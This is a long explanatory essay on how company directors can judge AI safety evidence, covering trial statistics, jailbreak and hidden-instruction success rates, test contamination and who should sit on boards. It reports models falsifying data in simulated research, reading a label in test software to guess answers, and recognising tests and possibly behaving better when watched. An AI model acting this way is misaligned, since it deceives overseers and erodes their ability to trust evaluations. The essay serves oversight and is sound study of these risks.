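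The most relevant incident is the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Axios reported that OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the incident as part of the testing procedure. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. The important question for a director is what will contain the next model when its safeguards are off for testing.

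OpenAI's public safety overview mentions no disagreement among its staff. Launch documents rarely mention any, so a director would have to ask the heads of testing and security whether anyone had wanted to delay the release.

Some of the unknowns came from a lack of time. The evaluator Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the testing period was so short. Directors could ask what Apollo would do with three more weeks and whether any likely result would change the decision. If so, they'd have a good argument for delay.

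The board would also need conditions for reversing the release. Reasonable conditions might be the discovery of a reusable jailbreak that gets past all the safeguards, or an unauthorised attack by Astra on a real system.

The published evidence suggests that OpenAI had good reason to restrict the advanced cyber features. It is harder to say whether the rest of the model was safe enough for everyone to use, because that depends on how well the safeguards work together and how much risk the directors had agreed to accept.

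### A shorter paper for a company that buys AI

The board of the bank that uses Heron needs much less information. Its directors can't change how the supplier trained the model, so three or four pages may be enough to cover the supplier's evidence, the bank's own tests, and its fallback and exit plans.

Boards tend to rely too much on the supplier. APRA (2026), the regulator of Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a group of large institutions in late 2025 and found that their boards relied heavily on suppliers' presentations and summaries without looking closely enough at risks such as unpredictable behaviour and the effect on critical operations. The bank's paper should therefore state which version of Heron the supplier tested, with which safeguards on, and whether the bank will use it in the same way.

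Small differences in how a customer connects to a model can change which safeguards apply. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, but not when customers use one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On some connections through a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. A buyer that read only the general description might rely on a safeguard it didn't have.

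The bank should test Heron on its own past loan files. Its board has decided that no more than 1 in 200 loan summaries may leave out a debt. If staff check 600 files and Heron leaves out no debts, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below that limit, provided the files resemble future applications. Checking only 50 files would be far too few, because a model that left out a debt in 1 of every 50 summaries would still have a 36% chance of passing. The bank should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

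A fallback is what the bank does when Heron is unavailable or wrong. Heron can become unavailable even when the supplier's safeguards work as intended, since OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors may stop legitimate tasks by mistake. If clerks are to take over, the paper should include how many applications they can handle in a day and when they last practised.

Exit means leaving the supplier for good. APRA found that few institutions had robust contingency plans or had tested how they would replace a critical AI provider. It also found little sign of contract terms on audit rights, model updates or notice of incidents. The bank's directors should ask how long a switch would take and whether anyone has tried it with real work, and they should do so before signing, while the bank can still bargain. If switching would take a year, the bank will have to accept almost any change the supplier makes.

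### Full reports and summaries

A frontier developer's evidence will not fit on four pages. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had more than 100 pages, and the August edition had 186, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). At two minutes a page, which is fast for technical material, a director would need about six hours to read the August report. Reading two to four such reports a year would take 5% to 10% of the time a typical US public-company director spends on board work.

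A long report can also hide important facts from people who try to read all of it. Most press coverage of the August report led with the higher misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The outlet considered a disclosure in the fourth section more serious. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic had not run its biological weapons filters on chats with contractors. Directors who read the first fifty pages carefully and skimmed the rest could easily have missed this.

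A summary saves directors time, but whoever writes it chooses what they see. OpenAI's seven-point overview of Astra's safety is fairly frank. It includes the unwelcome result on monitoring, as well as the finding that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But it leaves out the AI Security Institute's finding of 60 malicious runs in 499 and Apollo's warning about how little its results proved. Both are in the full system card, which the overview links to. A director who read only the overview would have had a more favourable impression of Astra's conduct than one who also read the card.

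Boards can keep most of the benefit of a summary if they set rules for it. The summary should include every result that missed its target, each outside tester's main criticism, and everything that got worse since the last version, with a page reference for each. The head of testing, or someone else who doesn't depend on the launch, should choose the findings that most weaken the recommendation and write a page about them, while managers can write the rest of the summary.

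Someone on the board should still read the whole report. Committee members could divide it, each reading one part in full and telling the others what the summary left out. They also need to know which version they have. OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of Astra's alignment tests six days after releasing the model. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report because it expected Anthropic to revise the text, and recommends that readers use the original. Directors should have the caveats before they decide, and managers should tell them about any later correction that might have changed their decision.

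## How can test results mislead a director?

Managers can report every test result accurately and still give directors a false impression of a model, usually without hiding anything. The testers may have run only a hundred trials to look for a fault that appears once in a thousand, or measured what a model knows when the board needed to learn what a person could do with it. Directors can catch many, but not all, of these problems by asking plain questions.

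### No failures in 100 trials

Suppose Heron's testers send it 100 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. A test of that size would probably miss a failure that happens once in several hundred requests, so Heron may seem never to help with dangerous requests even if it occasionally does.

If Heron's true failure rate is p, it gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through 100 independent trials with probability (1 − p)^100. By convention, statisticians reject a rate as too high if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that still fits the evidence is therefore the solution of (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

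| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits | Failures in a million similar uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. They also apply only to uses that resemble the trials. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a million requests will include about 100 dangerous ones, and a 3% failure rate would let about three of them through. A director therefore needs to ask how many trials the testers ran and how many dangerous requests the company expects.

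A test with few runs can easily miss a rare fault, as Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra show. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding nothing. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were plenty to detect the fault in that model. When Apollo's prompts explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the true rate under those conditions below about 0.015%.

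A small percentage can still mean many failures. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks produced serious flags in 0.063% of cases, and the company described this kind of misbehaviour as very rare overall. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

When a company reports a count of rare events, directors should also ask what it counted. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three security incidents, or about one in 47,000. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models, dates and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that there were no other incidents. Directors don't need technical training to ask these questions. If such an incident was possible in only a tenth of the runs, the rate among those runs was one in 4,700,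 ten times the overall rate.

### One attempt or ten

A high refusal rate can mislead a director because someone who wants dangerous help can try again after a refusal. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 59% after ten attempts (1 − 0.915^10) and 83% after 20.

Attempts are probably not independent, so an estimate that assumes independence could be too high or too low. Success may depend mainly on the request. In the extreme case, 8.5% of requests always work and the rest never do, so repeating a blocked request ten times would not help. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of clustering when AI models were asked the same easy questions several times. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of the questions right on a single try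 and 97.5% right four times in a row. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been about 91%. Most of the model's errors came from a few questions that it got wrong every time.

A real attacker, however, learns from each refusal and changes the request, which could raise the chance of success above 59%. Safeguards that follow an account over time could lower it. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk. The 59% therefore shows how fast small rates can add up, but it is a poor forecast of what any particular attacker would achieve. Directors would learn more from a test that gave attackers many tries and recorded how often at least one try worked.

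OpenAI has published such a figure for a different kind of attack, and it is also 8.5%. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, hid malicious instructions in material the model read while working. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6% chance of success. A director who saw both figures in one board paper might think the two risks were equal, even though the chance per attempt differed by a factor of 14. To avoid this mistake, directors can ask whether a rate applies to each attempt or to each attacker.

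### Right once or right every time

A company that relies on a model to do a job also needs it to be right repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues designed a test to measure how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. Its 544 questions come in 136 groups of four slightly different versions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average score fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

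Small gaps between models grew much larger when the researchers required consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries but by 29.4 points under this rule. Slight changes to a question could also change the results a great deal. In one group of questions about space and position, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors. A boardroom demonstration usually shows one try at one version, so it is weak evidence of how the system will perform all year.

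These failure rates are higher than a company should expect in everyday work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly. They did worst on logic questions that models almost always solved, while models often made mistakes counting objects, which people found easy. A director who assumes that a model can do whatever people find easy may therefore misjudge it.

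Directors should look at a model's best performance for some decisions and its consistency for others. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long simulated attacks. Astra completed nine of them at least once, but succeeded in only about three in five attempts on average. A board worried about misuse should focus on the nine out of ten, because an attacker can keep trying. The bank that uses Heron makes only one summary of each loan application, so its directors should ask what share of files Heron summarizes correctly on every attempt.

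### Low scores and little effort

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it. With many models, testers can choose how much the model reasons before answering. On the consistency measure in Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8% with minimum reasoning and 45% at a high setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 35% to 68% with more reasoning. The gain depends on the task. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on questions about images.

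The wording of a test's prompts can affect the results as much as the settings do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use, and found that prompts chosen for working well on one model could do little better than chance on another. A team that reuses last year's prompts on this year's model may therefore conclude that the new model lacks an ability it has.

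Testers also have to decide what to do when a model refuses to answer. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit, as it did with Astra's biological weapons questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for biological risks, left refused questions out of its scores. Testers can also use a version of the model trained not to refuse, but that version can score lower than the ordinary model. In a test of predicting how small changes affect a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the other version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher result.

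A lay director can't check the prompts, but can ask how the score changed the last time the testers put in more effort. If it was still rising when they stopped, they had not found the model's limit. If twice the time and computing power made no difference, a low score is better evidence of that limit. The director should also compare the testers' effort with the effort a determined attacker would make. A week of work by three people is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could achieve in a year.

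### Questions the model has already seen

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. Researchers call this contamination. A model can then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, like a student who saw the exam paper in advance.

OpenAI suspected contamination when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Astra got the same score even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. In one task, it failed to build an attack from the assigned flaw, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

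The new test gave OpenAI much stronger evidence that Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands, but its 20 items are too few for a precise score. If a model solved 15 of 20, the 95% range for its true success rate would run from about 53% to 89%. That may be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it has improved by five percentage points since the last version.

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so in a test of dangerous abilities it tends to make a developer too cautious. In a test of accuracy or good behaviour, it makes the model look better than it is, which is another reason for the bank to test Heron on the bank's own confidential loan files. OpenAI said which of its tests of Astra's conduct it had written after training was complete, and every board paper should include the same information about the tests it reports.

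A test can also give away its own answers. OpenAI asked models to choose which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without telling them that only one would. Some early versions of its models worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI's staff noticed because they had read what the models wrote while working. Directors can ask whether anyone read a sample of the transcripts or only looked at the scores.

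### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that can do this could behave better in tests than in real use, much as a restaurant kitchen may be cleaner on the day of an inspection. Even accurate test results would then be a poor guide to what customers will encounter.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 records of conversations and computer tasks. They scored each model on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Roughly speaking, a model that scores 0.89 will pick out the test 89% of the time when given one record from a test and one from real use. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the scores don't show how often a model thinks about being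 tested when nobody has raised the subject.

Other measurements come from what models write while they reason. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 28% of samples at the lower setting. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 also expressed this awareness significantly more often than the company's earlier models.

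Testers may not be able to easily train away a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and detected this awareness in their internal activity. In one model family, the awareness was present before the developers trained the models to follow instructions.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises some evidence that the effect is small. Sheshadri and colleagues compared how readily models complied when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not, and found a gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Knecht and colleagues found that models which said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. OpenAI checked its coding results by leaving out every task in which either Astra or its predecessor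 had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks.

That check is reassuring, but it can't account for a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested and the models' behaviour on safety tests changed, so this awareness can affect behaviour in at least some models.

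In October 2025, Anthropic withheld some results from its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests put the model in invented situations where it could commit blackmail or attempt a murder, and it often wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic explained that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). A director who hears that a model behaved well can ask how often it mentioned being tested, and how it behaved when it did not. The director can also ask what the model has done in real use, if the company has records.

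### Does the test measure the danger?

Tests are often named after a danger that worries people but measure something easier to score. Researchers use the term "validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a driving theory exam is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor test of whether they can park.

OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a biological weapon is laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn only by practice. It tests Astra on this partly with four sets of written questions. On questions about solving problems in virology experiments, 36 virology experts averaged 22% and Astra scored 56%, which a director could mistake for a poor mark without the experts' average. On questions about faults in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the 54% that OpenAI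 uses as its expert standard. Neither set requires anyone to handle a sample. The two are supposed to measure similar skills, but Astra scored above the experts' average on one and below the expert standard on the other.

Tests on simulated people can also mislead, because persuading a simulated person may be much easier or much harder than persuading a real one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test of whether the model could run a campaign to influence people. A version without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test no longer seemed hard enough to be informative and partly because the targets were simulations.

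OpenAI is retiring one of its biology tests because of how the test scored answers. Models designed DNA sequences and a second program predicted how well the sequences would work, but nobody made them in a laboratory. OpenAI feared it would become harder to tell whether a high-scoring model was skilled or was repeating the second program's mistakes.

To check a test's validity, a director might ask what a model with full marks would let someone do that they can't do today. If the testers can't say, the score should count for little in the decision. Directors should also ask how close anyone has come to observing the danger itself. An uplift study in a real laboratory is slow and expensive, but it needs fewer assumptions than a written exam.

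### "Not shown to be dangerous"

Suppose testers look for signs that Heron can help with cyberattacks and find none. They report that they "found no evidence" of the ability, but the summary given to the board says that Heron "does not have" it. The new wording presents an unsuccessful search as a finding that Heron is safe.

| Finding | Typical evidence | What directors can conclude |
|---|---|---|
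| Not shown to be dangerous | The testers looked and found nothing | Little, until they know how hard the testers looked |
| Cannot rule out danger | High scores on tests that may be too easy, or results that conflict | The model needs stronger safeguards until better tests settle the question |
| Shown to be safe | Skilled testers tried hard on realistic tasks, and the model fell well short | Ordinary safeguards may be enough until the model or its use changes |

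OpenAI's biological rating of Astra belongs in the middle row. The model exceeded the company's warning level on three of the four sets of written questions, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as having reached its High threshold, and said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. A director who read only "High" would not know that the company was still unsure.

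A rating can also move from one row to another. OpenAI first said only that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and had already tightened security when it confirmed the rating on September 1. The main advantage of treating "cannot rule out" as a separate finding is that a company can take precautions before a rating is confirmed.

A reasonable objection to so much caution is that testers may become unable to rule out danger for any new model, because improving models get nearly full marks on more of the older tests. If every model gets the strictest safeguards, researchers and doctors lose useful help, and the rating no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Boards can reduce this problem by asking managers which test would settle the question, what it would cost and when the results would arrive. If a finding of "cannot rule out" stays the same for a year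 and no better test is on the way, that is a sign that nobody is trying to resolve it.

Directors should also know how certain a test's pass mark is. OpenAI used four tests for its Critical biological threshold, and said it was difficult to set pass marks for three of them. It based those three marks partly on a survey of 14 experts. On a test of predicting which cells certain viruses can enter, the mark was 0.75 and Astra scored 0.45, so a somewhat different mark would not have changed the result. If Astra had scored 0.72, the result would have depended on the choice of mark, because the experts could easily have chosen 0.70.

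Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, which leaves more room for judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, but held this view "with some uncertainty".

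The same rating can also rest on weaker evidence than before. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had outgrown its best tests. Directors should ask separately what the rating is and how confident the company is in it. Otherwise they may see "low" in two successive reports and assume nothing has changed.

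### What a director can judge without technical training

A lay director can check the papers for consistency, including whether the summary matches the body of the report, whether a percentage means the same thing on page 4 as on page 40, and whether managers have replaced a test since the last meeting. Managers often have good reason to replace a test, but doing so interrupts the trend in results. When OpenAI introduced replacements for two biology tests, it reported the old tests' results one last time, and a board can ask for the same overlap.

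Directors can also easily ask how much effort went into testing, because the answer comes in days, people and numbers of attempts. They can compare these figures with those for the previous model and weigh them against the importance of the decision. If the company spent six months training a model and four days testing it, directors can ask why without understanding the tests.

Disagreement among experts is useful even to a director who can't tell who is right. When METR objected that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, a director could have asked both sides what result would change their minds. If they had named the same experiment, the board could have asked for it to be run. If neither could name one, the disagreement was probably about how much risk to accept, which is a question for directors.

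The evidence boards neglect most is how accurate the testers' past predictions were. Before each major test, the board can ask the head of testing to write down the expected score and a range. After a few models, the directors will have a record of these predictions and the results. If a team's results keep landing above its range, the team does not understand how fast its models are improving, and the directors should allow a wider margin the next time it says a threshold is far away. The board can also keep a list of corrections to test results. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on its health tests 19 days after release because it had set up the tests incorrectly.

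Other questions need an expert to judge the answers. A director can ask whether the prompts drew out the model's best performance, whether a virology exam is a fair substitute for laboratory work, or whether two safeguards fail independently. But a capable scientist may sound equally confident whether the answer is right or wrong. The director can still ask whether the recommendation to release Heron would change if the answer were wrong. If so, someone with the right training has to check the answer before the board votes. Otherwise, the board can go ahead without settling the point.

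## Do directors understand enough about AI, and does adding experts help?

A director who asks whether Heron's two safeguards fail independently may not be able to judge the answer. Boards therefore have to decide how much every member must understand and how much they can leave to a specialist. AI literacy can be divided into three levels: knowing the terms, questioning a result, and judging a method.

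| Level of literacy | What a director can do with Heron's board paper | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the terms | See that a residual risk of 3 in 1,000 is a share of attacks, not of users | Every director |
| Questioning a result | Ask how many attacks the testers tried, what the 3 in 1,000 assumes and what would change the recommendation | Every director |
| Judging a method | Decide whether the test of independence was sound and whether the attackers were skilled enough | One or two directors, or an independent adviser |

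The whole board is responsible for the decision, so a director who can't question the evidence has to vote on trust. Directors can question a result mostly with careful reading and ordinary arithmetic, but judging a method usually requires years of work in the field. A board of ten machine-learning researchers, though, would probably lack people who understand accounts, law or how to replace a chief executive.

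### How directors rate their own boards

In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of directors said their board needed to strengthen its AI skills to oversee more effectively. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies and let each choose up to three skills. More than twice as many chose AI as chose any other skill. But only 27% called specialised expertise, in AI or any other field, very important in the next director they recruit, while 81% said the same of fit with the board's culture and ways of working.

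These answers can be consistent, though PwC sees a disconnect between them. Directors rated each quality separately, so a director who wants a colleague to fit in may also want an expert. A board can also improve its skills by training its current members. Other answers support PwC's reading more strongly. Of the directors who wanted at least one colleague replaced, 39% gave insufficient expertise as a reason, up from 21% a year earlier. Only 36% said their board considered skills gaps when planning succession.

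Directors elsewhere are more satisfied. In the Bermuda edition of PwC's *Caribbean Corporate Governance Survey 2026* (2026), 63% said their boards received enough education on AI, though only 41% strongly agreed that their board had the skills to oversee it. For *Board effectiveness* (2026), PwC and The Conference Board asked more than 500 senior executives a broader question, about digital transformation. Of these, 34% said their board was not keeping pace with it, as did half of those in financial services.

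All these surveys measure confidence rather than knowledge. None tested directors by, for example, asking them to find a mistake in a board paper. A director who knows little about AI may not realise how much there is to know, and one who has just spent a day with the testers may feel less sure than before. Ratings also depend on who gives them. Among executives who sat on their company's board, 95% rated it good or excellent, compared with 17% of those who rarely dealt with it. PwC suggests that closer contact gives executives a more nuanced view, but they also have an obvious reason to think well of a board they belong to.

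Some sponsors of these surveys sell services to boards and would benefit if directors concluded that they needed help. PwC offers board assessments and AI sessions for directors, and other surveys come from companies that make software for board meetings. The surveys' figures may still be right.

### What Australia's regulator found

The findings of Australia's financial regulator, APRA, are stronger evidence, because its supervisors looked at boards from outside. In its letter of April 2026, APRA reported on the large banks, insurers and pension trustees it had examined in late 2025. Their boards were keen on AI's benefits, especially for productivity and customer service, but many were still developing the technical literacy they needed to challenge managers effectively on its risks. This probably helps explain why they relied so heavily on suppliers' presentations, since directors who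 can't question a result have little else to judge it by.

The letter does not give the number of boards or explain how the supervisors judged literacy. APRA also chose the institutions rather than sampling them at random, so its findings may not hold for smaller ones.

APRA now expects boards to understand AI well enough to set the institution's direction on it and to provide effective challenge. It also expects them to oversee an AI strategy that fits the institution's risk appetite, with monitoring that covers suppliers and clear triggers for action when a system does not work as expected. APRA said in a press release that it was not proposing additional requirements at this stage, but in its letter it warned of stronger supervision, and enforcement where appropriate, for institutions that fail to manage AI risks adequately.

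This amounts to asking every board to be able to question a result. The letter does not tell boards to appoint an AI expert, and the wrong kind of expert might not help. A former head of IT, for example, could easily repeat a mistake APRA noticed at institutions, which tended to treat AI as "just another technology" and so missed problems such as models whose behaviour changes over time.

### Who counts as an expert?

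Estimates of how many boards have an AI expert differ too much to be based on the same definition. Business Chief (2026), a trade magazine, cites a finding by The Conference Board that 2.7% of directors on S&P 500 boards have disclosed expertise in AI. If a typical board has 11 members, that is about one expert for every three boards. But Morgan Stanley's *Governance and AI Adoption* (2026) cites data from ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, showing that two-thirds of S&P 500 companies have at least one outside director with AI skills.

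Counts of expert directors can rise because companies change what they report, as happened with cybersecurity. Many companies publish a skills matrix, a table in which directors tick the subjects they know. Shapira and Nili (2024) found in *Specialist Directors* that the number of S&P 500 directors listed as having cyber expertise rose from 25 in 2016 to 723 in 2022. Biographies described only 275 of those 723 as experts. Of the 570 who had joined the list since 2019, 348 appeared because their company had added a cybersecurity row to its table. A director who helps to choose new board members told the researchers that, under outside pressure, "everybody's checking every box". One company counted three directors as having gained the expertise by attending a training programme.

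Some investors told EY, another accounting firm, that an entry for "technology" may no longer be specific enough. A nominating committee could ask what a candidate has built, tested or broken, because someone who ran sales at an AI company may know the market very well but be unable to judge whether a red team did its job.

### Do companies with expert directors do better?

Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* describes a study by MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, which searched the biographies of 28,779 directors at 2,788 US-listed companies with more than $1 billion in revenue for words linked to AI and other new technologies. The study counted a board as digitally and AI savvy if at least three of its directors were, and 26% of boards met that standard. Their companies' return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' investment) averaged 10.9 percentage points above the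 industry average, while the other companies averaged 3.8 points below it.

This correlation may arise because successful companies attract expert directors, not because expert directors make companies successful. The companies with savvy boards were also much larger, with an average market value $15.5 billion above their industry's average.

The result also depends on the choice of words. In 2019 the centre found a similar advantage with an older list. When it used that list again in 2024, 72% of boards passed and the advantage had disappeared. It returned only when the researchers updated the list. They think the older skills had become ordinary. Another possible explanation is that successful companies are the first to put new technologies into their directors' biographies. This kind of study can't establish Weill, Woerner and Banner's claim that being AI savvy "gave their companies a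 significant performance edge".

Profit is also a poor measure of safety, because a board that is good at finding profitable uses of AI may accept more risk. A study by Hasija and colleagues, summarised in *Enhancing AI Governance* by Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, looked at misconduct instead. Companies had less misconduct when their lead independent director combined expertise with independence, motivation and enough time for the job. This evidence is closer to what a safety committee needs, but it is another correlation, and well-run companies may simply choose better lead directors.

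Shapira and Nili, however, report a persistent finding that boards with a wider range of skills do not perform better, possibly because directors with little in common find it harder to communicate. They also note contrary evidence on nearly every point in this debate.

Companies may also get little from experts because they don't give them a proper role. Tufford and colleagues followed 1,120 large and mid-sized companies in developed markets in a study from the research institute of MSCI, an investment-data company. Between December 2021 and June 2025, the share with an AI expert on the board rose from 15% to 25%. But only 14% had one who was also independent, had a financial interest in the company's success, sat on fewer than four boards and held an influential position, such as a seat on the audit or risk committee. Experts most often lacked an influential position.

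The study did not examine whether companies with well-placed experts had fewer AI failures. Its count of experts is also less certain than its reported accuracy suggests. The researchers used an AI model to identify experts from directors' biographies, and estimated from a check of 254 biographies that it was 97% accurate. But only about 2.5% of directors with a published biography counted as experts, so a method that labelled no one an expert would have been about as accurate.

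The requirement that directors have a financial interest suits ordinary companies better than it suits a committee that decides whether to delay an AI model, because a director with valuable shares has a reason to want the launch. The OpenAI and Anthropic bodies described earlier take the opposite approach, either excluding shareholders' interests from safety decisions or using trustees with no financial stake.

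To show that experts cause better decisions, researchers would need something like a rule that forced some companies to appoint them and left similar companies alone. Shareholders have demanded experts anyway. In a settlement with shareholders over the 737 MAX, Boeing agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety and to keep at least three with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The demand was sensible even without proof that it would work, because nobody recalled the old board asking whether the larger engines would be safe.

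### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's safety committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI's releases. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop a widely used training method in which people compare or rate a model's answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. Few directors are better prepared to judge how a model was tested. If OpenAI's managers reported that a model had behaved well in tests, he could assess whether those tests would catch a model that behaves well only when tested.

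The committee had relied heavily on its chair, Zico Kolter, for technical knowledge. Two technical members can check each other's reasoning, and the committee keeps some expertise if one leaves.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the foundation describes his role at the company as a nonvoting observer. As an observer, he has no responsibility for the company's growth. This arrangement also appears to meet OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general to name a second director who sits only on the foundation's board.

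Christiano's appointment limits his work as a senior technical adviser in the government. He will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models, including those of other companies. Regulators, developers and boards are competing for the same small group of people.

Many of those people also have ties to the industry. Gesser, Juergens and Regner warn in *Board Oversight of AI* (2026) that AI experts may have investments in AI companies or business relationships with suppliers. Christiano's years at OpenAI help him understand how the company works, but he may sometimes have to judge methods that grew out of his own research.

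### Do the other directors stop asking questions?

Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise, also fear that directors will defer to an expert colleague and lose the incentive to learn about AI themselves. Researchers call this deference authority bias. Nili and Shapira (2024), writing about specialist directors, give the energy company Enron as an example from financial reporting. Deference could be worse with AI, because the other directors may not notice when the expert goes beyond their field. For example, a machine-learning researcher has no special ability to judge a virology exam, but colleagues may trust their judgment anyway.

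Directors who have no expert colleague still defer to somebody, usually the managers who wrote the board paper. An independent colleague with no launch to defend is safer to trust. An expert on the board also has advantages over one whom managers bring in. Shapira and Nili point out that overconfident managers seldom ask for advice that might prove them wrong, but can't avoid a director who disagrees with them.

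Appointing several experts may reduce the problem. One board chair told the MIT researchers that a single digitally savvy director had changed little, and that when there were two, "they talked mostly to each other". With three, the chair said, digital questions became part of every board conversation. Companies with only one or two such directors did not have better financial results in the 2019 study, which fits the chair's account but doesn't prove it.

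Three AI experts would be too many for most boards. Gesser and colleagues think only a very small percentage of companies have AI so fundamental to their business that they need even one. They add that appointing one could raise questions about why the board has no expert on other risks, such as cybersecurity. A frontier developer clearly needs an AI expert, and should probably have at least two. The bank that uses Heron could manage with none if it can get independent advice.

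The chair can also run meetings to limit deference to the expert. For example, the other directors could question managers before the expert speaks. The expert would then explain any remaining doubts in words that colleagues can repeat. The board isn't ready to vote on Heron if only the expert can explain the reasons for approving it.

But a busy expert is of limited use. Shapira and Nili describe one cybersecurity specialist who joined six boards between 2019 and 2023. Specialists may also feel they have done their share once they have dealt with their own subject, and leave more of the other work to their colleagues.

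### Training and standing advisers

Most boards learn about AI from their own managers. In a survey of governance staff for Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 77% of respondents at public companies said their boards had received briefings or education sessions from management in the previous six months. Only 26% had heard from outside experts, and 14% had considered AI expertise when recruiting directors. Management briefings are a good way for directors to learn the terms and how the company uses AI, but a less promising way to learn how to question results, because managers have little reason to teach directors to find fault with management's work.

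Hands-on sessions may do this better. NACD's *Director Essentials* describes an insurer whose directors reviewed AI lawsuits with the company's lawyers and outside experts, and another company that used immersive AI scenarios in compulsory training. The directors of the bank in the Heron example could compare ten of its loan summaries with the original files. A director who finds a missing debt will probably remember it longer than a slide about error rates. But ten files are far too few to estimate an error rate, and directors can easily give one vivid failure or impressive demonstration more weight than thousands of recorded results.

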